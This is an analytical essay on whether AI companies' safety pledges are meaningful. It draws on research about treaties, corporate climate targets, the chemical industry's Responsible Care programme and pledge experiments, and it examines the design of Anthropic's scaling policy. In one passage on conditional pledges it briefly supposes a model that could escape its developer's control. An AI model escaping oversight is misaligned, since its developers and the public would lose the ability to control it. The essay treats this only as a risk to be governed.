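AI companies have been publishing safety frameworks for only three years, and a dozen frameworks are too few for statistical analysis. Governments have signed treaties for centuries, and more than a thousand large companies have set targets for their greenhouse gas emissions. In these fields, researchers can sometimes measure both how ambitious a pledge was and how much of it the government or company delivered.

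### Why a good record may mean little

In the early 1990s several scholars pointed out that countries keep most of their treaties, even though they are rarely punished for breaking one. They argued that when a country falls short, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or events outside its control. They concluded that other countries should offer help, insist on openness, and make little use of penalties.

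In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use a story about school orchestras to explain why they think this evidence is misleading. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that hasn't. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

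Governments also choose their own commitments, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that they promised little. To interpret the rate, we need to know how far the treaty makes countries depart from what they would have done without it, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation. The difference between an ambitious commitment and a modest one is nearly the same as a difference in depth.

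In the first SALT agreement, signed during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based missile launchers at existing levels. The United States wasn't building any more, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. SALT II still allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so a country could keep both agreements while expanding its arsenal.

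They also use a simple model to show why deeper treaties are harder to keep. Two countries charge tariffs of 100 percent on each other's goods and agree to lower them. Each would gain by cheating, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods without cooperation is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of ending cooperation forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A pause commitment is deep in this sense, since a company could gain a great deal by ignoring it, and nobody has threatened much punishment for doing so.

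Downs and colleagues support their argument with selected treaties and don't calculate how often countries break deep ones. To judge a treaty's depth, they also have to guess what would have happened without it. For example, they treat the Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as shallow because most of the cuts came before countries ratified it. But companies may have made those cuts because they expected the treaty. Governments also later tightened it into an almost complete phase-out, so a modest commitment can lead to a much more demanding one.

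They also concede that the START treaty cut the two powers' nuclear warheads by about 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. They answer that the collapse of the Soviet system had made such cuts easier. That may be right, but if they can reclassify any demanding treaty that countries keep as an easy one, their theory is hard to test.

Researchers can test the effect of pledges directly by running the same game with and without them. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2025), Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim put 371 participants in Singapore into groups of three. Each player chose how much to produce. Producing more earned a player more money but raised everyone's risk of losing their earnings for the round to a disaster. In some versions, players proposed limits on their own production, voted on the whole set of proposals, and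 then decided individually whether to join the agreement.

In the basic pledge version, players joined 85 percent of the time, and those who joined stayed within their limits 90 percent of the time, but production did not fall. The average limit was 25.4 units, while players in groups without pledges produced only 23.5. Only a third of the pledges were below what the player had produced in the opening rounds. Fines for exceeding a limit raised compliance to 98 percent but still did not reduce production, since players could avoid a fine by setting a generous limit or staying out of the agreement.

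The stakes were small, and each participant negotiated online with only two strangers, while an AI company negotiates with more parties. But the experiment shows that people can keep nearly all their promises without changing what they do.

### Ambitious treaties that countries broke

None of this proves that a deeper treaty would have done more good, since countries might have broken it. Downs and colleagues consider the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, and also the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Downs and colleagues also mention the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan had left the treaty before it started building that ship in 1937, so this was closer to a withdrawal than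 a breach.

Yet the signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships and built almost no new battleships for over a decade. An agreement just to freeze their fleets, even if all had kept it, would probably have removed far fewer ships. This is one of the better historical cases for an ambitious pledge that people partly break. The cheating still did harm, because a country that respected the limits could face heavier ships than it had planned for, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

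Modest wording doesn't guarantee success either. Mediterranean countries agreed on an anti-pollution plan by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased.

The history of oil tankers suggests that the form of a promise can matter as much as its difficulty. Tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with seawater for balance and then pump the oily water out at sea. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil they could discharge, but they discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for the seawater. The new tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost every owner complied.

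An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the right tanks, but few people can see what it does in the middle of the ocean. Port authorities could also detain a ship without a certificate, and detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Scholars on both sides of the debate cite this case as support, one side for its openness and the other for its penalties, but both seem to have been necessary.

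### Can an empty promise become useful later?

Governments that torture prisoners have signed treaties against torture, which is one of the closest parallels in diplomacy to safety-washing. Researchers disagree about whether such promises do any good in the long run.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared countries that had ratified human rights treaties with countries that hadn't, using data on 166 nations over nearly forty years in five areas of law. The ratifiers generally had better records, but they often broke their obligations. In a shorter article for general readers, Hathaway wrote that the torture practices of countries in the Convention against Torture were, on average, almost indistinguishable from those of other countries.

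In some of Hathaway's analyses, countries that ratified a treaty did worse than similar countries that had not. She attributes this to governments getting credit for ratifying while hardly anyone checks what they do next. That credit can relieve pressure for real change. Critics of AI pledges likewise say that companies use them to keep regulators away.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, agree that governments often ratify human rights treaties for show, and that some then become more repressive. But they also describe a "paradox of empty promises": as more countries sign, human rights gain a worldwide legitimacy that campaigners can use, even against governments that never intended to comply. In their data, countries with stronger ties to international campaign groups treated their people better.

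That finding doesn't show that the treaties gave the campaigners their leverage. Countries where people can join international organisations freely tend to be less repressive anyway, so campaigners there might have made progress without a treaty to cite.

In her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Beth Simmons argues that a human rights treaty creates leverage by putting a subject on the national agenda, giving lawyers something to cite in court and making people more willing to organise. She found the clearest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships. People in stable democracies already have most of these rights, and demanding them in a dictatorship is too dangerous.

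Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988. Ten years later British police arrested him in London, and Britain's highest court relied on the convention to rule that he had no immunity for torture committed after the treaty became binding on both countries. The British government eventually let him go home because of his health, but a promise he could hardly have made sincerely had removed much of his legal protection.

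All these studies face two difficulties. Governments choose whether to ratify, so ratifiers differ from other countries in ways that are hard to measure. Torturers also hide what they do, so researchers rely on reports by monitors such as Amnesty International. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had become stricter over the years, which made it look as if nothing had improved. After he corrected for this, countries in the Convention against Torture had better records than others. Hathaway's bleak finding on torture may therefore partly reflect stricter monitoring.

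I expect this kind of leverage to be weaker for AI pledges. Pinochet's ratification took ten years to matter, and a treaty stays in force unless a government formally leaves it, whereas Anthropic's pause commitment lasted 29 months.

### Do companies miss their hardest climate targets?

Companies' climate targets resemble AI pledges more than treaties do, because a company sets its own target and usually faces no legal penalty for missing it. If ambition were the main reason for broken promises, the companies with the hardest targets should miss them most often.

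By contrast, *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016) found that companies with more difficult emissions targets completed a higher percentage of them. It used reports that companies send to CDP, a nonprofit that collects emissions data. The result is especially strong because completing the same percentage of a more difficult target takes a larger cut. A company that aims to cut emissions by 10 percent has completed 80 percent of its target once it has cut them by 8 percent, while a company that aims for 30 percent has to cut them by 24 percent.

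The effect was weaker where companies offered money for reaching the target. It was stronger for projects that required new knowledge, although laboratory studies have found that difficult goals help less with complex tasks.

The main weakness is that companies set their own targets. A company that has already found a cheap way to cut emissions can announce an impressive target and meet it, so the target may have contributed nothing. Aldy also shows that corporate targets often mirror government goals and policies, so some companies may have promised what they expected the law to require.

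In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined what happened when 1,041 companies reached the 2020 deadline for their emissions targets. On average, these companies had promised to cut emissions by about 24 percent.

| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Received press coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 12 | 48 |
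| Failed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

A target counts as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it before the final results were due, without having achieved it. Some of these companies had replaced the target with a tougher one for a later year. But where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the company's own emissions data, 63 percent would have missed. If that share held for all 320 disappeared targets, about 290 companies, or 28 percent of the total, fell short, including the 8 percent that officially failed.

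More ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. Together with the earlier study, this is fairly good evidence that aiming too high isn't usually why companies miss climate targets. It is weaker evidence about extremely ambitious pledges, because a 24 percent cut over several years is hard but plainly possible, and few of these companies had promised anything as hard as security against government hackers.

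Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, the tone of its press coverage, shareholder proposals or its environmental ratings. The exception was MSCI, a leading ratings firm, which lowered its scores for companies that had missed *unambitious* targets. Announcing a target did bring companies better press and higher ratings, so they could benefit from setting one even if they later missed it.

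Of the 78 companies that broke their pledges and whose reports the researchers found, only 26 acknowledged the failure. The press covered only three failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. After articles with the failure in the headline, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by almost 6 percent and FedEx's by about 4 percent, relative to what the wider market would predict. Two share prices prove very little, but the pattern is discouraging for companies that are thinking of admitting a failure.

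Targets disappeared more often in countries with compulsory environmental reporting or a carbon price, perhaps because companies under more pressure have more reason to hide a failure. They disappeared less often where the press was freer. The study relies on companies' own reports to CDP. The pandemic also made 2020 unusual, though only 15 percent of the disappearances happened that year.

### Does reviewing a pledge change conduct?

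Countries in the 2015 Paris Agreement write their own climate pledges and then review each other's. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this process with 195 students in Germany.

The students played in groups of five. Each had five chips worth 10 cents apiece and fifteen worth a euro apiece, which they could keep or contribute. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group contributed everything. The players first chose a group target, then made individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions, or at the end.

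In every version of the game, the average target was higher than the average pledge, and the average pledge was higher than the average contribution. Expecting a review, either after the pledges or at the end, raised the group targets that players proposed by about 13 chips, but contributions rose much less. The best result came from the review at the end, where players contributed 19 percent more and the average risk of disaster fell from 84 to 62 percent, but a difference that size could be due to chance.

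Every group that contributed a lot had pledged a lot, but many groups with high pledges contributed little. One or two players who gave almost nothing in the first stage could ruin their group's result, partly because the others then gave less.

The grades are evidence of whether people prefer a broken ambitious promise or a kept modest one. In the review at the end, each extra chip a player had pledged made their grade about 0.16 points worse if their contributions stayed the same, while each extra chip they contributed made it a little over 0.3 points better. Suppose one player pledged ten chips and gave six, and another pledged four and gave four, like the two invented companies in the first section. Compared with the second player, the first loses about 1 point for the bigger promise and gains about 0.65 for the bigger contribution. The modest player gets a slightly better grade, even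 though the ambitious one did more for the group.

For each extra chip they pledged, players gave about 0.3 chips more, all else being equal. The pledges were not assigned at random, so generous players may simply have promised more. When players gave grades before anyone had contributed, the highest pledges earned the best grades. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that the announcement earned praise, but in this game all the players could see who had failed to keep their pledges.

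### The chemical industry's pledge

After a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry faced a collapse in public trust. Its main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to join. Members promised to follow a long list of practices on pollution, accidents, transport and dealing with the public. At first no outsider checked whether they did, and the association didn't expel companies that fell behind.

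In their 2000 paper *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety program, with other chemical companies. They used a federal register of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 and weighted the chemicals by how poisonous they were. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies could join for the reputation and leave the work to others, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

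The companies in the association were larger and dirtier to begin with, which may explain their slow progress. Toxic releases also cover only part of what members had promised. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that the programme had raised pollution at members' plants compared with similar plants elsewhere, but in a separate paper they estimated that it had cut accidents by about two thirds.

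If both results are right, the companies worked on the part of the pledge that also protected themselves. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and kills its workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. AI companies may show a similar pattern, because they have more reason to stop thieves from copying an expensive model than to reduce risks that fall mostly on everyone else.

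### Can talk lead to action?

*CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a 2013 article by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, argues that a gap between what a company says about its social responsibility and what it does can be a normal stage of improvement. People usually treat such a gap as hypocrisy, but the three writers reason that an organisation often has to describe what it wants to become before it knows how to get there.

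They argue that talking is also a way of acting. When a chief executive publicly says that the company will stop polluting a river, employees can cite the statement in a budget meeting, and campaigners can ask about it every year. If critics insisted that companies announce only what they have already achieved, companies would say less, and employees and campaigners would have less to cite. Karnofsky has the same worry about treating every loosened safety policy as a disgrace.

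An obvious problem with the theory is that companies can use it to excuse almost anything. A company that has done nothing for ten years can say that it is still aspiring. The organisational theorist Nils Brunsson, whose work Christensen and his colleagues draw on, had already pointed out that talk can replace action. A strong statement may satisfy the people who demanded change, and the company then has less need to act. In 2020 Peter Winkler, Michael Etter and Itziar Castelló argued that the outcome depends on whether managers allow disagreement. Managers who don't may end up mainly persuading themselves.

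Companies' promises to reach net zero emissions by about 2050 provide a rough test of what Christensen and his colleagues didn't measure. Few companies can know how they will keep such a promise. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) reports that among 1,972 large companies, the number with a net zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. The paper compares companies, before and after they adopted a target, with similar companies that hadn't adopted one.

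Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that companies' targets are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". They found no large or immediate fall in emissions after companies announced them. Most of their estimates pointed to small reductions but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Companies did improve some of the more demanding parts of how they manage climate risk. These improvements often began shortly before the announcement, so the target may have been one step in a change already under way.

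Their emissions data end in 2023 at the latest, only a few years after most of the promises, so it is early to judge targets for 2050. There is reason for pessimism, though, because Jiang and colleagues report that companies that set their first emissions targets later tended to have worse environmental records. This might mean they had noticed how little happened to those that missed their targets.

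### How far these lessons apply to AI

The finding about selection applies best to AI. AI companies choose their own promises, as countries and companies do in all these fields, so a high compliance rate should be interpreted with the same caution.

The lack of punishment for missed climate targets is a weaker guide to AI. Journalists could hardly follow a thousand companies, and few readers would care about most of them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment drew immediate criticism. But with so few companies, one company's breach can also matter much more than a missed emissions target at one of a thousand companies, which barely affects the climate.

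AI also changes too quickly for some of the slower benefits of pledges to appear. Governments had years to strengthen the Montreal Protocol, and campaigners could wait a decade to use a treaty against Pinochet. Dangerous AI models may arrive before a pledge has had time to change a company's culture.

AI safety is also harder to measure than emissions. Emissions data are messy, especially for a company's suppliers and customers, but a tonne of carbon dioxide means the same thing in every report. AI companies have no common unit for how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon. They can more easily promise safeguards that an inspector could see, as tanker owners did with their tanks, but those may not be the safeguards that matter most.

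Emissions pledges and AI safety commitments differ most in how much partial success is worth. A company that promises to cut its emissions by 30 percent and manages 20 has delivered about two thirds of the benefit, and it can try to make up the rest later. That favours ambitious targets even when companies miss them. If an AI company protects its model weights against most attackers but one still steals them, it can't get them back. Barrett and Dannenberg's game is closer to this case. A group that aimed for 100 chips and contributed 50 faced the same certain loss as a group that promised and contributed nothing, and its members had fewer chips left.

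## Can a pledge be both ambitious and keepable?

A company has options between a demanding promise with no way out and an easy one. It can make part of a pledge firm and the rest aspirational, tie the pledge to what rivals do, attach a penalty to leaving it, or give outsiders a say over changes. Each design makes a demanding pledge easier to keep, but usually because it requires less of the company in some situation.

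### One rule in four forms

Suppose, to use the Carnegie Endowment's example, a company promises not to release a model that can coach an amateur through making a biological weapon unless it has filters that a determined user can't get past. A rival then releases a model with that ability and no such filters, while the company's own filters need another six months of work.

| Form | Wording | What the company may do now |
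|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | We will not release a model above X without Y. | Wait until Y is ready |
| Conditional | We will not release a model above X without Y as long as our rivals follow the same rule. | Release at once |
| Costly escape | We will not release a model above X without Y unless a rival has done so and we first declare that our own release is unsafe. | Wait, or make the declaration and release |
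| Aspiration | We aim to have Y in place before we release a model above X. | Release at once and explain why it missed the goal |

Under the unilateral form of the pledge, the company loses customers for six months. If it can't bear that, it has to break the rule, rewrite it, or persuade itself that its model is below X.

The conditional pledge and the aspiration both let the company release the next day. They differ only if the rival has installed the filters, because then the conditional pledge still binds the company.

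With the costly escape, the company compares the cost of waiting with the cost of making the declaration. Say each month of waiting costs $100 million, and the declaration would cost $200 million in lost contracts, lawsuits and departing staff. The company would keep the rule if the filters were a month away, but if they were six months away, waiting would cost $600 million, so it would make the declaration and release without them.

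The harm from the release depends on the type of danger. A would-be poisoner can already use the rival's unguarded model, so a second unguarded model may add little harm until the rival fixes its filters. But if the worry is that a model could escape its developer's control, a second such model adds a new danger, so the case for letting a company follow its rival is much weaker.

### A firm minimum with aspirations on top

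Anthropic uses this design in version 3 of its policy. The company promises to maintain its existing protections whatever others do, and puts harder safeguards into public goals and recommendations for the whole industry. The promise is fairly easy to believe, and lawmakers can still read what Anthropic thinks safety would take. Karnofsky wants the company to be able to hand the recommendations to a government that asks what it should enforce.

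The obvious abuse is to list every expensive promise as an aspiration. Williams and Freund suggest some cheap additions to the firm part. Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. A company can always decide to spend money or hold a vote, but it can't be sure of solving a research problem on time. A promise about effort could therefore be quite ambitious and still keepable, though it would need a clear definition. OpenAI made a promise of this kind when it pledged a fifth of its computing power, but its safety team never learned how to calculate that share.

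Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even its minimum.

Two of Anthropic's rules could raise that minimum over time. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to the description or report any noteworthy change. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. If several companies adopted this second rule, improvements could spread without anyone promising them in advance. But Anthropic judges the evidence and the cost itself, so it could usually find a reason not to act.

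### Pledges that depend on rivals

A company that ties its pledge to its rivals' conduct avoids being the only one to stop. The wording of the condition matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. Suppose a rival is using a powerful model internally and won't say how it protects the model. A company that promised to follow the rule unless it learned that a rival was breaking it must still follow the rule, but it wouldn't have to yet if it had promised to do so once it had strong evidence that every rival was doing the same.

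Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic changed its default safeguards. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defends the weaker default. He argues that companies know little about each other's safeguards and even less about each other's unreleased models, so a stricter default might force Anthropic to pause for lack of evidence even when nobody thought a pause would help. He describes these commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and says solving a coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism.

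When companies write their pledges separately, each may also wait for another to go first. In a joint agreement, they could settle on the same threshold, evidence and starting date. A September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate such an agreement immediately and let third parties verify it.

### Would rivals want to stop?

Karnofsky's deeper objection to relying on coordination is that he strongly disagrees with the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather stop together than race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Karnofsky says that some companies, which he doesn't name, are not far behind the leaders and would see a unilateral pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

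The answer depends on whether the rival prefers stopping together to racing. We can't infer this from his observation, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side would also take advantage of the other's pause, even though both prefer stopping together. The table ranks the outcomes for two kinds of rival, with 4 as the best.

| Outcome | Reluctant rival | Eager rival |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rival continues | 4 | 4 |
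| Both stop | 3 | 2 |
| Both continue | 2 | 3 |
| Only the rival stops | 1 | 1 |

Both the reluctant rival and the eager one would exploit a unilateral pause. The reluctant rival would agree to stop together if it could check that the other side was complying, because its payoff would be 3 instead of 2. The eager rival would refuse however the conditional pledge was worded.

A government could still make the eager rival stop, or the rival might become reluctant if it started to lose. Karnofsky similarly thinks that companies are more likely to accept a pause backed by regulation if they don't expect to win without one, and that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw.

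Anthropic's official explanation is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem", while Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem. If he is right about the eager companies, conditional pledges will do very little to restrain them, and Anthropic should put its effort into laws. But if most rivals are reluctant, a joint agreement is worth a lot of effort.

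There is little evidence yet about how rivals respond to a pause. Anthropic's November slowdown covered training as well as releases. The company postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch report. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Amodei said he could extend it if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), which suggests investors didn't expect the company to lose the market to a competitor. But six weeks is short, and the share price doesn't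 show what competitors did with the time.

Karnofsky may be right about rivals, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic's first policy looked unconditional. Habryka replied that if the commitment had always depended on other companies adopting equivalent policies, Anthropic could have said so directly. He called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

Habryka's argument is stronger. Suitable wording was easy to find, since METR published a suggested escape clause a week after Anthropic released its first policy. Anthropic added a condition about ordinary competitors in 2024, but put it in a footnote. A plainly conditional pledge would probably have earned the company less praise in 2023, but fewer people would have taken jobs there or defended it because of a promise it hadn't meant to make.

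### Making escape expensive

An escape clause can make a pledge more durable if the penalty for using it is large enough. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) explain why this is true of trade agreements, most of which let a country suspend its obligations in some circumstances.

In their model, two countries first negotiate a penalty for using the escape clause and then set their trade barriers repeatedly. In each period a shock, such as a sudden fall in the price of imports, can increase the pressure on a government to protect its own companies. Leaders know how much pressure they face at home now, but not how much either country will face later. A government under extreme pressure can raise its barriers for one period, pay the penalty and return to the agreement. The other country doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the clause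 itself later.

If using an escape clause carries little or no penalty, governments use it constantly and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too high, a government that suffers a severe shock abandons the agreement altogether. If there is no escape clause, many governments won't sign. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that countries do best with a moderate penalty, which makes agreements easier to reach and more durable.

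The company with unfinished filters faces the same choices. Suppose that openly breaking its rule would cost it $500 million in lost trust.

| Cost of the declaration | Filters one month away (waiting costs $100 million) | Filters six months away (waiting costs $600 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Declares and releases | Declares and releases |
| $200 million | Waits | Declares and releases |
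| $1 billion | Waits | Breaks the rule |

If invoking the escape clause costs $10 million, the rule barely constrains the company. At $1 billion, the company breaks its promise without invoking the clause, because that is cheaper than waiting. Only the middle price leads the company to wait when the delay is short and openly invoke the clause when it is long.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed a penalty of roughly this kind. As a last resort, a company could continue past its limits if it told its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling "is no longer safe". It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for every developer, including itself. METR expected companies to put more effort into safeguards to avoid such an admission. The proposal didn't require companies to tell the public, though a statement like that to a whole workforce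 would probably leak.

Nobody can say how much using the escape clause would hurt an AI company. In trade, a country that uses the main escape clause has to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurts or accept equivalent barriers against its own goods. An AI company owes nobody compensation, so it suffers only if people react to its declaration, and Karnofsky doubts that they would. He would now tone down the wording about immediate danger. That would let a company use the clause without saying something it doesn't believe, but it would also weaken the deterrent to using it.

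The clauses that companies adopted require less. OpenAI's requires a public announcement, and Anthropic's 2024 clause committed it to making a case for regulation to the US government. Neither company would have had to call its own work unsafe.

A trade barrier is also easier to reverse. The company in the example can withdraw its model or add the filters later, but it can't undo an attack that someone planned with the model's help in the meantime.

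Governments have also avoided paying for the main escape clause by accusing foreign exporters of dumping, or selling their goods unfairly cheaply, and imposing duties on them. This usually costs them less, and Rosendorff and Milner cite economists who regard such measures as a poor man's escape clause. An AI company can get out of a commitment even more easily by rewriting its policy, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, without invoking an escape clause. A penalty for using an escape clause is therefore of little use if the company can change the rule without one.

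### Notice periods and outside approval

A notice period would slow down rewrites. Suppose the company in the example had promised to announce any weakening of its rules 90 days in advance but could still strengthen them at once. When its rival released first, waiting about three more months for a rewrite to take effect would cost it $300 million. The honest declaration would now be cheaper, at $200 million. Staff and lawmakers would also have time to respond to a rewrite before it took effect.

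Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, without advance notice. California's SB 53 even lets a company publish a change after it takes effect.

No one outside Anthropic's management and board has to approve a change to its safety promises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can reject Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, but it can't block the removal of a safety promise. A veto over changes that weaken the promises would be a natural extension of its role.

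Companies could also abuse these rules by describing a weakening as a clarification, or by giving notice of so many possible changes that nobody pays attention. An approver whom the company helped choose might never refuse a change. One who refused too often could trap the company in a rule that no longer made sense, which is what Karnofsky fears most about rigid commitments. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy change hard. An outside approver might be able to tell good reasons from bad ones, whereas a company under commercial pressure is badly placed to judge its own.

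Karnofsky says that revising the policy was slow and difficult, and that he would like somewhat less friction next time. But that friction was all inside the company, so it gave outsiders no warning.

### Outside verification

All these designs depend on facts that companies can dispute or hide. In the example, somebody has to decide whether the model is above X, whether the filters work, and whether the rival released without them. If the company decides all three, it has a lot of discretion even under the strictest wording.

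Anthropic has set fairly strict terms for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there. Between them, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish their concerns, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

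The reviewers can't stop a release, however. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and make their decision before the reviewers receive it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

Suitable reviewers are also hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. He doesn't expect government agencies to want to comment publicly on particular companies. He concedes that Anthropic should ideally have made review compulsory at a lower threshold, and says it didn't partly because time was short.

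A law could deal with some of these problems. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the legislation the company proposed in June 2026, argues that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the proposal would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. It also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. No company can create that system by itself, because an evaluator it picks will always have a reason to please it.

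Most of what such a system needs doesn't exist yet. OpenAI made its own proposal for governing frontier AI eight days before Anthropic's. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises OpenAI's proposal for covering how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure a model's abilities, where the thresholds would be, or who would do the assessing. Until these exist, a rival that has installed safeguard Y will struggle to prove it, and a company with a conditional pledge can keep saying its condition hasn't been met.
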